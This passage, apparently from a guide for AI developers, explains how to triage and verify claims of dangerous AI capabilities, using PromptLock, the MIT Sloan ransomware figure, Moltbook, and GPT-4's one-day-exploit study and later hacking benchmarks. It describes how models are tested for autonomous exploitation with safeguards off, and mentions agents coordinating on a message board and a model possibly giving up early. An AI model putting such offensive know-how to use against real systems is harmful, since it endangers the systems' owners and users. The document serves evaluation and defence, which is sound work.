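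ESET didn't find out who had made the sample until the researchers behind it recognised their own work and got in touch, which resolved the matter. The recipient of a report can't count on this happening, but it can ask straight away whether anyone has seen the program used against a victim. In this case, ESET said from the start that it had seen no such use.

The discovery that PromptLock was a university prototype showed that criminals had not built it, but did not settle whether the model could do what ESET described. The prototype did use gpt-oss-20b to write the scripts. If OpenAI had assessed the model as unable to do this, a university prototype would be as good a reason to recheck that assessment as a criminal's program. ESET stood by its description of PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

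SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* pointed out that criminals were already using AI, even though ESET had been mistaken about PromptLock. In the same month as ESET's announcement, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude in a campaign of theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations.

### The MIT Sloan paper

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The working paper, dated April 10, 2025, carried the name of the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products.

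Siegel and colleagues got the number by counting every attack by eight criminal groups that they said used AI, whether or not AI had played any part in the attack. Those groups accounted for 2,272 of the 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%.

The 81% figure therefore depended on the evidence that each group used AI. For four of the eight groups (LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat and BlackBasta), the table of groups cites only an advisory from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Gooding (2025) reported in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories mentions AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 of the attacks. Without them, the share falls from 81% to 20%, even if the other four groups used AI in every attack.

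The paper had other warning signs. Siegel and colleagues gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. The table also reverses the attack counts that the text gives for two groups, which doesn't change the total but suggests nobody proofread the central result.

Opening the cited advisories takes perhaps an hour. Gooding's article appeared on October 30, and by the next day MIT had taken the paper offline, after it had been public for more than six months. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) had repeated the figure to security professionals as "comprehensive, real-world data". According to Techzine, MIT said it was preparing a revised version.

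### The Moltbook posts

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents were supposed to talk to each other while people watched, launched on January 28, 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents appeared to invent religions and languages and plan private channels that humans couldn't read. Many took these as evidence that agents had begun to organise themselves. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared one such post. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a human pretending to be a bot had written it.

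Several checks cast doubt on the posts, and the quickest was finding out who owned the accounts. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into some of the viral posts and, according to AIChief, linked two prominent ones about secret communication between AIs to social media accounts run by humans. ArtReview reports that the people behind such posts had AI-related businesses to promote.

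The security company Wiz examined the site itself and found an exposed database that let outsiders read and change everything on the platform (*Hacking Moltbook*). Anyone who found it could have posted as any agent or rewritten existing posts. The database also showed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Roytburg (2026) reported these findings on February 2, five days after the launch, and MIT Technology Review's article followed on February 6.

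None of this proves that humans wrote all the posts, or even most of them. Posts arrived through an API, an interface for programs, and the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly says in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that it is "close to impossible to measure" what produced them. There is also a large middle ground in which a person tells an AI what to write about and the AI writes the words. Anyone who receives a claim like this should ask for the agent's instructions and its own log from before the post, because the post alone can't show who wrote it.

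When a report is debunked, a developer should record that result for that report without becoming less willing to investigate similar ones. After the Moltbook episode, for example, developers could easily have begun dismissing stories about agents organising on message boards, but in the Hugging Face incident later in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents did coordinate through a message board.

### Adapting a decision tree from software security

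Security teams cannot fix every software flaw at once, and one way they rank them is the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, and CISA later developed its own version. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues recommended building an equivalent for reports of dangerous AI capabilities.

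In SSVC, an analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to a decision rather than a score. In CISA's version (2022), the analyst first asks whether attackers are using the flaw, and chooses from no evidence, a public proof of concept and active use. The next questions are whether attackers can automate the attack and whether it gives them partial or total control of the software. Finally, the analyst rates the stakes as low, medium or high, based on how much essential services depend on the software and how badly people could be hurt.

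If a flaw has a public proof of concept, can be exploited automatically, gives attackers total control, and has medium stakes, the decision is "Track*". This means the organisation should watch the flaw closely but can patch it on the usual schedule. If attackers start using the flaw, the decision rises two levels to "Act".

The four decisions could carry over to capability claims as follows.

| Decision | For a software flaw | For a capability claim |
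| --- | --- | --- |
| Track | No action needed now; patch on the usual schedule | The finding contradicts nothing in the assessment. File it and look again if new evidence arrives |
| Track closely (Track*) | Watch for changes; patch on the usual schedule | The finding would contradict an assumption, but the report lacks what a rerun needs. Send questions and set a date to return to it |
| Attend | Involve supervisors; patch sooner than usual | The finding would contradict an assumption and the report is complete enough to test. Assign someone to reproduce it |
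| Act | Involve senior leaders; patch as soon as possible | The harm would be severe and others could repeat the result now. Start reproducing it immediately and tell whoever can restrict the model |

The developer also needs to adapt the questions. It asks how strong the demonstration is (a bare assertion, a log with a method, or an independent rerun) rather than whether attackers are using a flaw. The question of whether attackers can automate exploitation becomes whether the attacker in the developer's risk model could repeat the result with publicly available tools. The question of partial or total control becomes whether the model completed the whole dangerous task or only one step. To judge the stakes, the developer considers the possible harm and how much of its safety case depends on the assumption in question.

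The start-up's email in the previous section, which reported a zero-day but included almost none of the details, would start at "track closely". At that level, the developer only needs to send one reply with a list of questions. If the start-up sends its scaffold and logs, the claim moves up to "attend".

Developers shouldn't copy CISA's tree exactly, because only four of its 36 paths end at "Act", and all four require evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. An AI developer following that rule would have to wait until someone was harmed before choosing "Act". CISA has since issued a stricter directive, announced on June 10, that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer others (CISA, 2026). Under the decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, an agency has three days to fix a flaw on a publicly exposed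 system if attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, even if CISA doesn't list the flaw as exploited. Inside Privacy reports that CISA cited AI's effect on how many flaws people find and how much time there is to fix them.

Missing information is a bigger problem for AI. CISA's tree has no "unknown" option, and analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which CISA acknowledges requires reliable historical evidence. There is little such evidence on capability claims, so a developer would do better to allow "unknown" as an answer and ask the claimant for the missing information.

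An AI developer should also hurry when a reported method is already public, because anyone can now copy it. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*, which sets out the CERT Coordination Center's decision tree for choosing reports, says the center normally declines those that are already public. That makes sense for a coordinator, whose main job is to put people in touch before publication. The center also normally declines reports that its analysts don't find credible, but it makes an exception worth keeping for public reports that involve several suppliers, the most useful kind of attack and a significant risk to public safety.

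### Why an unlikely claim can be worth checking

A worked example shows why doubt alone is a poor reason to set a claim aside. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that 2% of the claims arriving through some channel are true, so the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 49. A new claim arrives with a complete log. The developer believes that true claims are ten times as likely as false ones to come with such a log, so it multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio of 10. Then an independent team reruns the experiment and succeeds. If a rerun succeeds for 80% of true claims and 4% of false ones, success has a likelihood ratio of 20.

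| Evidence so far | Odds (true to false) | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the claim itself | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Complete log (ratio 10) | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| Successful independent rerun (ratio 20) | 200 to 49 | 80% |

If the rerun had failed instead, the probability would have dropped from 17% to about 4%. That is still twice the starting figure, because on these assumptions one in five true claims fails a rerun.

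The multiplication is valid only if the rerun provides independent evidence. If the second team used the claimant's scaffold, and the scaffold accidentally gave the model the answer, both teams would succeed even if the model lacked the capability. With a likelihood ratio of 3 for such a rerun, the final probability would be only 38%.

Suppose that a check costs $8,000 and that missing a true claim costs $5 million. If the check always catches a true claim in time to prevent the loss, it is worth running when the claim has more than a 0.16% chance of being true ($8,000 divided by $5 million). Before anyone opened the log, the new claim had a 2% chance of being true, more than ten times that threshold. Even if the check cost $80,000, the threshold would be 1.6%, still below 2%. The true threshold might be somewhat higher, because checks can miss true claims and false confirmations cost money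 too. But $5 million could be far too low, especially if the developer counts harm to strangers as well as its own losses.

The developer should rank claims by how much expected harm an hour of work could prevent. It has to rank them because staff time is limited. Few people have both the skills and the clearance to do the work, and hiring more takes months. If money were the only constraint, the developer should check nearly every claim.

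Ranking claims by the expected loss prevented per hour of checking can put a less likely claim first. Suppose claim A has a 17% chance of being true, would cost $5 million if missed and would take 80 hours to check. Claim B has only a 2% chance of being true, but would cost $50 million if missed and take 40 hours to check. Checking A prevents an expected loss of about $10,600 per hour, compared with $25,000 for B. The developer should start with B, even though it is probably false.

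A developer can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop checking. If it would tighten access whether or not the next rerun succeeded, the rerun can wait and the staff should move on to another claim.

### What the source and the motive reveal

Some sources are more reliable than others, so a developer can reasonably consider who sent a report and what they stand to gain.

Academics gain from publishing something new and from being noticed. The NYU team hadn't meant to start a scare, but Raz told CyberScoop that it was "a stroke of luck", and that the coverage had become widespread because PromptLock was described as being in the wild. Academics also have reputations to protect and usually describe their methods, which makes their claims easier to check. An institution's name is a poor substitute for checking those claims, as the MIT Sloan paper showed.

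Security vendors benefit when a threat looks large and new. ESET sells protection against malware, and a "first" attracts attention. Vendors also have skilled analysts and see real attacks, so they may be the first to notice something true. ESET described what PromptLock did accurately, and its mistake would have been much worse if it had left out the words "proof of concept". Stenberg, who had more reason than most to resent AI-written bug reports, works with the AI security companies AISLE and ZeroPath on curl. (AISLE also has a commercial interest in the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, which a later section covers.)

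A rival AI company may want to make a competitor's model look dangerous, or its own look equally capable. But it also has the computing power and expertise to test a model properly, which few other outsiders have. The developer should ask a rival for the same logs it would ask anyone else for, and may want a third party to rerun the test, since neither company will readily trust the other's results.

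CERT/CC counts a reporter's history of low-quality reports against a new one, but a developer can't check that history when the reporter is anonymous. Anonymity also protects people who have good reasons to withhold their names. If an anonymous report includes prompts and code that the developer can run, the reporter's identity hardly matters.

A claimant's sincerity is also weak evidence that a report is true, because a sincere person can pass on something a model made up. Stenberg notes that many of the people who sent curl false reports believed their reports were valid, because they had relied on AI output and couldn't tell that it was wrong.

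The source should therefore affect where a claim starts in the queue, but matter less as evidence comes in. Suppose a developer gives a vendor's claim a 1% chance of being true and an academic's claim a 4% chance. That difference could decide which claim the developer investigates first. If both sources then provide a complete log and a successful independent rerun, with the same likelihood ratios as before, the probability rises to 67% for the vendor's claim and 89% for the academic's, and both are far too likely to ignore. The developer shouldn't then lower the probability of the vendor's claim again because of the vendor's motive, unless that motive casts doubt on a particular piece of evidence, such as a log that the vendor could have edited.

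A claimant's motive can also suggest where to look for errors. A company that sells a scaffold is unlikely to invent a result, but it may have reported only its best run or credited the model with work that the scaffold did. A bounty hunter may have exaggerated the severity. The developer can check those points first. If it finds no problems there, the claimant's interest in the result is no reason to reject it.

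## Reading a claim closely: GPT-4 and known software vulnerabilities

In April 2024, four computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could break into real software by itself. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) set an AI agent to attack 15 known vulnerabilities. Given the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of them, while nine other models exploited none. Ten days later, security researcher Rohlf (2024) argued in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that GPT-4 had probably just looked up exploits that other people had written.

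Both titles claim more than the evidence supports, and a careful reader could have worked that out at the time from the two texts alone.

### The experiment

Fang and colleagues needed flaws they could reproduce in a sandbox, so they chose open-source software. They dropped any flaw they couldn't get working, for example because a component was missing or the description was too vague. That left 14 flaws from the CVE catalogue, two of which share a CVE number. They added ACIDRain, an attack from a 2017 research paper on how online shops handle simultaneous transactions. Most of the 15 flaws are in websites and web applications, and eight are rated high or critical in severity.

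The agent was 91 lines of code that connected GPT-4 to a terminal, a web browser, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. It used ReAct, a framework in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. In a prompt of 1,056 tokens (perhaps 800 words), the researchers urged the model to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. The agent could also retrieve the CVE description of the flaw. ACIDRain has no CVE entry, and in the paper's diagram the researchers tell the agent to hack the site "using ACIDRain".

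The researchers judged by hand whether each attack had worked, but they don't say what counted as success. For flaws such as cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another person's browser, success could mean anything from showing a harmless pop-up to taking over an administrator's account.

For comparison, they ran the same agent with GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, and tried two security tools, ZAP and Metasploit.

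### What the numbers mean

| Test | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with the description | 13 of 15 (87%) | 62–96% |
| The same, only flaws newer than GPT-4's training data | 9 of 11 (82%) | 52–95% |
| GPT-4 without the description | 1 of 15 (7%) | 1–30% |
| Each of the nine other models, with the description | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0–20% |

The intervals, calculated here with the Wilson method, which suits small samples, show which true success rates are compatible with each result. The method assumes that the 15 flaws were drawn at random from a larger population, but they weren't, so the real uncertainty is greater.

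All four results are pass@5, meaning a flaw counted as exploited if at least one of five attempts succeeded. GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of single attempts, a figure that appears in a table and in the cost estimate but not in the abstract. Five attempts on each of 15 flaws makes 75 runs, so about 30 succeeded. Even on the 13 flaws it exploited at least once, the agent failed in more than half of its attempts.

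The 7% result combines two abilities, finding a flaw and exploiting it. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those. Fang and colleagues also report that it found 55.6% of the flaws newer than its training data. That can't be right if there were 11 such flaws, because no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. Five out of nine does, so they may have used a different denominator. The slip doesn't affect the main result, and anyone with the run logs could quickly resolve it.

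The cost figures add up. An average run used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens, which cost $3.52 at OpenAI's prices. Dividing by the 40% success rate gives $8.80 per successful exploit. The comparison with human labour is much weaker. Fang and colleagues assumed that an expert charges $50 an hour and takes half an hour per flaw, or $25, but no expert attempted the 15 flaws.

The other baselines are weak too. Fang and colleagues couldn't run the two security tools on several of the flaws, and they say these tools can't exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, so the tools were almost certain to score zero. The open-weight models seemed to be much worse at using tools, so they may have scored zero because they couldn't operate the agent, not because they knew nothing about hacking. According to The Register, the researchers had no access to Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's main commercial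 rivals. The finding that only GPT-4 could exploit the flaws therefore covers just ten models, and the other nine were clearly weaker.

### Testing Rohlf's objections

Rohlf's main objection is that the answers were online. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were no more than a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to all of them. The agent had web search, and Daniel Kang, the project's senior researcher, told The Register that such agents can follow links in CVE descriptions. The agent could therefore have read a working exploit for most of the flaws in the test. It is unclear whether it did, because Fang and colleagues don't report which pages it opened.

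Web search also undermines one of the paper's precautions. Fang and colleagues stress that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised them. But an agent that can search the web doesn't need to have memorised anything. (These 11 are not necessarily the same as the 11 with public exploits, which Rohlf doesn't list in full.)

The test without descriptions doesn't answer Rohlf's objection, even though the agent presumably still had web search and almost always failed. The agent couldn't look up the exploit for a flaw without knowing which flaw it was. Its success rate would therefore have fallen sharply whether GPT-4 had been copying exploits or devising them when it had the descriptions.

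To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to keep the description and turn off the search, but they report no such test. At $3.52 a run, repeating all 75 runs that way would have cost about $264.

Rohlf ran a similar test on one flaw, apparently the one in runc, a tool for running software in isolated containers. He gave GPT-4 only the CVE description, and it failed because the description leaves out a detail that the public exploits include. But the agent exploited the runc flaw, so it must have got that detail by searching or by exploring the target system. I think this is decent evidence for Rohlf's view of this flaw.

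 It's weak evidence about the other 14, since he doesn't say how often he tried or whether he gave GPT-4 any tools.

Public exploits can't explain every success either. The agent exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two successes had no exploit that he could find. The number is probably three or more, because one of the agent's two failures, a flaw in a program called Hertzbeat, had an exploit in its advisory and so was probably among Rohlf's 11. The flaws without public exploits may have had detailed write-ups instead, as ACIDRain did.

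The 1,700 tokens of output, spread over an average of 24 actions per run, come to about 70 tokens per action, so any exploits the agent wrote must have been short. This fits Rohlf's description of them as simple, but we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 copied them.

Rohlf also objects that the sample was small and favoured software that is easy to rebuild. He is right, and Fang and colleagues describe the filtering openly, although they don't say how many vulnerabilities they discarded. A handpicked sample can show that GPT-4 can exploit some known vulnerabilities, but not that it can exploit 87% of them, or even most.

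Rohlf's last objection is that nobody could check the work, because Fang and colleagues released no prompts, code or model outputs. They did publish the list of flaws, which let Rohlf look for exploits, and they offered the prompts on request. But the unpublished prompt may have been the most important part. An evaluation by Mary Phuong and others at about the same time had found much weaker hacking ability, and Fang and colleagues guessed that the prompt largely explained the difference.

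Rohlf also overreaches. He shows that the paper doesn't prove GPT-4 devised exploits, but his title says agents can't exploit these flaws at all. In the text he accepts that GPT-4 is useful for automation and calls the agent an "intelligent scanner and crawler". But an agent that finds a public exploit, adapts it to a target and runs it has still exploited the vulnerability.

A safety assessment mainly needs to determine how much this helps an attacker who can also use a search engine. If the public exploit is a single command, a novice might manage without GPT-4, and the uplift is small. The uplift could be large if the novice would get stuck adapting the exploit or wants to attack a thousand sites. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Rohlf tested novices, so the 2024 dispute did not settle how large the uplift is.

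### The researchers' position and later work

Kang's summary was narrower than the paper's title. He told The Register that GPT-4 can "autonomously carry out the steps to perform certain exploits" that open-source scanners can't find. That could be true even if the agent looked up every step. He didn't think hiding information about flaws was a workable defence, and hoped the research would encourage people to install security updates promptly. He also suggested a "two-tiered approach", with a limited model for the public and a fuller one for authorised developers, according to Siebel School's *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*.

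The group's next paper studied the harder task of exploiting a flaw without being given a description of it. Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reproduces the abstract, in which the researchers say that earlier agents performed poorly on flaws they didn't know about in advance. They call these flaws "zero-day", meaning unknown to the agent but not necessarily to the software's makers. They attribute the poor performance to trouble with long-range planning and with exploring many possible flaws, and report that a team of agents does better. Kang's group later helped build CVE-Bench, an automatically scored benchmark covered in a later section.

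### Did OpenAI ask for the prompts to stay private?

The Register reported that OpenAI had asked the researchers not to release their prompts. In the paper's ethics statement, the researchers write that they disclosed their findings to OpenAI before publication and that OpenAI "explicitly requested" that they not release the prompts to the broader public. OpenAI did not immediately respond when The Register asked for comment, so both accounts come from the researchers. They are probably accurate, since OpenAI could easily have contradicted a false statement about itself in a widely read paper.

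The request covered only the prompts, so it doesn't explain why Fang and colleagues left out the scoring criteria, the number of successes for each flaw and a list of the web pages that the agent opened. They could have published all three without making an attack easier.

OpenAI was also in a better position than Rohlf to check the claim. It knew about the finding in advance, could ask for the prompts, and ran the service the agent used to access GPT-4. If it still had records of those runs, it could have seen whether the model was copying.

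### A headline that the evidence supports

Several reports overstated the claim. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* generalized from 13 handpicked flaws to most vulnerabilities. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* described publicly known flaws as unknown ones. The same mistake appears in AI-generated text in the OECD's *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities* got the type of flaw wrong and added that GPT-4 was "consistently better and faster than human professionals". Other coverage, such as ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, played the claim down.

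The strongest sentence that the evidence supports is something like this:

Researchers report that their GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 selected flaws in open-source software at least once in five attempts, and that 40% of all attempts succeeded. The agent could search the web and was told which known flaw to attack.

This is still a notable result for April 2024. A small program attacked real software for a few dollars a run, without a person guiding each step. The sentence doesn't establish whether GPT-4 devised the exploits, and it doesn't cover typical flaws or actively defended systems.

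### A checklist for reading capability claims

The same seven questions work for most reports of a dangerous capability:

1. **Task.** What exactly did the model have to do? Finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and running somebody else's exploit are different abilities.
2. **Help given.** What did the model get from people, tools and the internet? Look for any route by which it could have obtained the answer.
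3. **Baseline.** What would have happened without the model? A useful comparison has the same tools and information, and a real chance of succeeding.
4. **Scoring.** Who decided that an attempt had worked, and by what test? Did anyone check how it had worked?
5. **Attempts.** Does the headline figure describe the average run or the best one?
6. **Sample.** Where did the tasks come from, and how many did the claimant discard?
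7. **What was withheld.** Which missing item could change the conclusion, and does the stated reason for secrecy cover that item?

When an answer is missing, the reader should write the claim in its weaker form without assuming that the answer is unfavourable. Fang and colleagues' agent may have worked out several exploits on its own.

### What happened next

By 2026, researchers had run much stronger tests of the same ability. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code.

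The scoring deals with Rohlf's main objection. To succeed, the agent must retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run and rejects the success if the first agent used an easier flaw or reproduced a known public exploit.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, with the models' safeguards off and the targets' standard defences disabled. Turning those defences on reduced the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

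Those scores are 17% and 13%. Next to the 87% from 2024, they could give the impression that AI had got worse at hacking. In fact the tasks had become far harder. Cost shows the same thing. GPT-5.5 used about $35 per task, so dividing by its success rate, as Fang and colleagues did for GPT-4, gives roughly $259 per exploit instead of $8.80. (Wang and colleagues also list an average of $23 for successful runs, but that leaves out the money spent on failures.)

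Applying the checklist to ExploitGym reveals some limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employees are among its authors, although the academic authors designed the benchmark, and the Mythos Preview results came from a collaboration with Anthropic. Low scores may also understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, but it may have been giving up early, since it spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and Opus 4.6 spent 67.

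Anthropic ran a test closer to the 2024 one. It gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, which reveal roughly where the flaws were, and the model built 8 working exploits without help. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 patched flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of attacks on a whole company network. In April, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The new network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

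*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The five hours in the headline refers to a single run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, which is still cheap for breaking into a hardened network. AISI had taken five months to build the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and its chief executive said they had expected it to last much longer.

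The checklist narrows this claim too, but much less than it narrowed the GPT-4 claim. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it can beat this network reliably, but this is only one network. Even so, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools rather than following published instructions. AISI had not seen this kind of experimentation and tool-building in its earlier networks.

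### Weak evidence and forecasts

Rohlf's objections were mostly sound, but they concerned what one paper had shown about one model. He limited his reassurance to "current state of the art models". Anyone who took his post as a reason to stop testing for this ability would have been badly wrong within about two years.

Kang's forecast has held up better than his paper's title. In April 2024 he expected GPT-5 and later models to be much more capable than the tools then available to unskilled hackers. The experiment gave him little basis for predicting when, since he and his colleagues had found only one model that could do the task. But models were improving quickly, and most of what the agent lacked, such as planning and better website navigation, was the kind of thing developers were already working on.

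A developer that received the 2024 claim could reasonably have recorded it as unproven for GPT-4. It should have dated that judgement and rerun the test on each new model with web search switched off. Each rerun would have cost a few hundred dollars at 2024 prices.

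## Success rates, repeated attempts and selected demonstrations

A claimant who runs a model a hundred times and publishes only the one run that worked is showing a real success, but can mislead readers about what the model can do because they don't see the 99 failures. The same problem arises when a claimant tries twenty prompts, tasks or models and shows only the best result. A mild case was GPT-4's 87% success rate with repeated attempts, compared with 40% for single attempts.

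A low success rate doesn't make a capability harmless, because attackers can retry. Anyone checking the claim needs to know how often the model succeeds and what an attacker loses when it fails.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Suppose a model solves one task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The model fails an attempt with probability 1 − p, and fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it succeeds at least once is therefore:

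pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 2%, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A claimant who runs the model 100 times therefore has about an 87% chance of getting at least one success to show.

Testers usually estimate pass@k from a larger batch of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that include at least one success. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, a model that succeeds in 8 of 100 runs has an estimated pass@10 of 58%.

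Developers also report pass@k, with different values of k. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI has used pass@12 for capture-the-flag exercises and pass@16 for simulated networks, and Anthropic has used pass@8 for attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Anyone comparing an outside claim with a developer's assessment should check that both used the same k.

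The formula doesn't apply if the claimant improves the prompt after each failure. The hundredth attempt then benefits from what the claimant learned in the first 99, so its success is partly due to the claimant.

### Why the formula misleads when tasks differ

The formula applies to a single task. If the tasks in a test differ in difficulty, using their average success rate in the formula gives too high an answer for any k above 1. Extra attempts do little for tasks the model nearly always solves, and they may not be enough for tasks it almost never solves.

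*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* gives a made-up example with three tasks and two sets of success rates. The table below presents each set as a separate model, with results calculated for 20 attempts.

| | Success rates on the three tasks | Average for one attempt | pass@20 if every task had the average rate | Actual average pass@20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
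| Model A | 0.1%, 70%, 90% | 53% | Nearly 100% | 67% |
| Model B | 5%, 10%, 25% | 13% | 94% | 84% |

Model A's success rate on single attempts is four times Model B's, but Model B solves more of the tasks when each model gets 20 tries. An evaluator who tested each task once would rank Model A above Model B, which is the wrong order for an attacker who could make 20 attempts.

In real tests, the share of tasks that remain unsolved often shrinks slowly with more attempts. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, describe a common pattern in which this share is proportional to k^−α, where k is the number of attempts and α is usually between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. On a single task with a 2% success rate, by contrast, going from 100 to 400 attempts cuts the chance of total failure from 13% to 0.03%. *How Do Large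 Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the difference to a concentration of very hard tasks. Repeated attempts quickly raise the chance of solving any one task, but harder tasks remain unsolved and hold the average down. A claimant who has measured pass@5 therefore can't use the simple formula to predict what a thousand attempts would achieve.

### How many runs a replication needs

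A developer trying to reproduce a rare success can easily fail by chance. The table shows how many runs the developer needs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and how often it would see none in 30 runs.

| True success rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success | Chance that 30 runs all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 4% |
| 2% | 149 | 55% |
| 1% | 299 | 74% |

If 30 runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of 30 failures in a row. Dividing 3 by the number of failed runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. A report that testers couldn't reproduce a capability therefore means very little unless it includes the number of attempts.

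The claim in the worked example on ranking reports had a 17% chance of being true once its log arrived. If the claimed success rate is 2% and false claims never produce a success, 30 failed runs would lower that probability only to 10%, while 149 would lower it to 1%. At $35 a run, roughly what GPT-5.5 cost per task on ExploitGym, 149 runs would cost about $5,200.

Comparing two models can take even more runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of AI agents fixing real software bugs, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. Scores still varied substantially at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output least random. A claimant who reports that a new scaffold adds two or three points may therefore have measured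 noise. The right number of runs also depends on the test, since *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that stability varies with task difficulty and model ability.

Tests of dangerous capabilities often use far fewer runs, because each one is long and expensive. On Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI lists every other model, including the newer Claude Mythos 5, at 0 of 10. If the two Mythos models were equally good and three of their twenty combined runs succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. AISI was therefore right to draw no strong conclusion from Mythos 5's failure, a decision Anthropic reports in that model's system card.

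### Choosing what to show

Reporting only the best of several results inflates the success rate, even if the claimant counts every run behind that result. Suppose a claimant writes 20 prompts and tries each ten times, and the model's true success rate is 10% with every prompt. There is a 77% chance that at least one prompt will succeed three or more times. The claimant could then sincerely report that this prompt triples the success rate.

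Searching for a good prompt is legitimate elicitation, and attackers do it too. But the claimant should test the best prompt again on fresh runs and report the success rate from those runs instead of the rate from the search.

More attempts also give a faulty scorer more chances to make a mistake. If a scorer wrongly passes 5% of failures, a model that fails all 20 tasks in a test will still get at least one "success" 64% of the time. Over 100 failed attempts, the chance rises to 99%. (The next section covers how to catch such errors.)

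Selected examples are much less misleading when the claimant describes the selection. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. They then published the two exploits that they thought best demonstrated its abilities. Readers can therefore tell that these are the best two of at least 21 successes, and that the model had already discarded the 60 least promising flaws.

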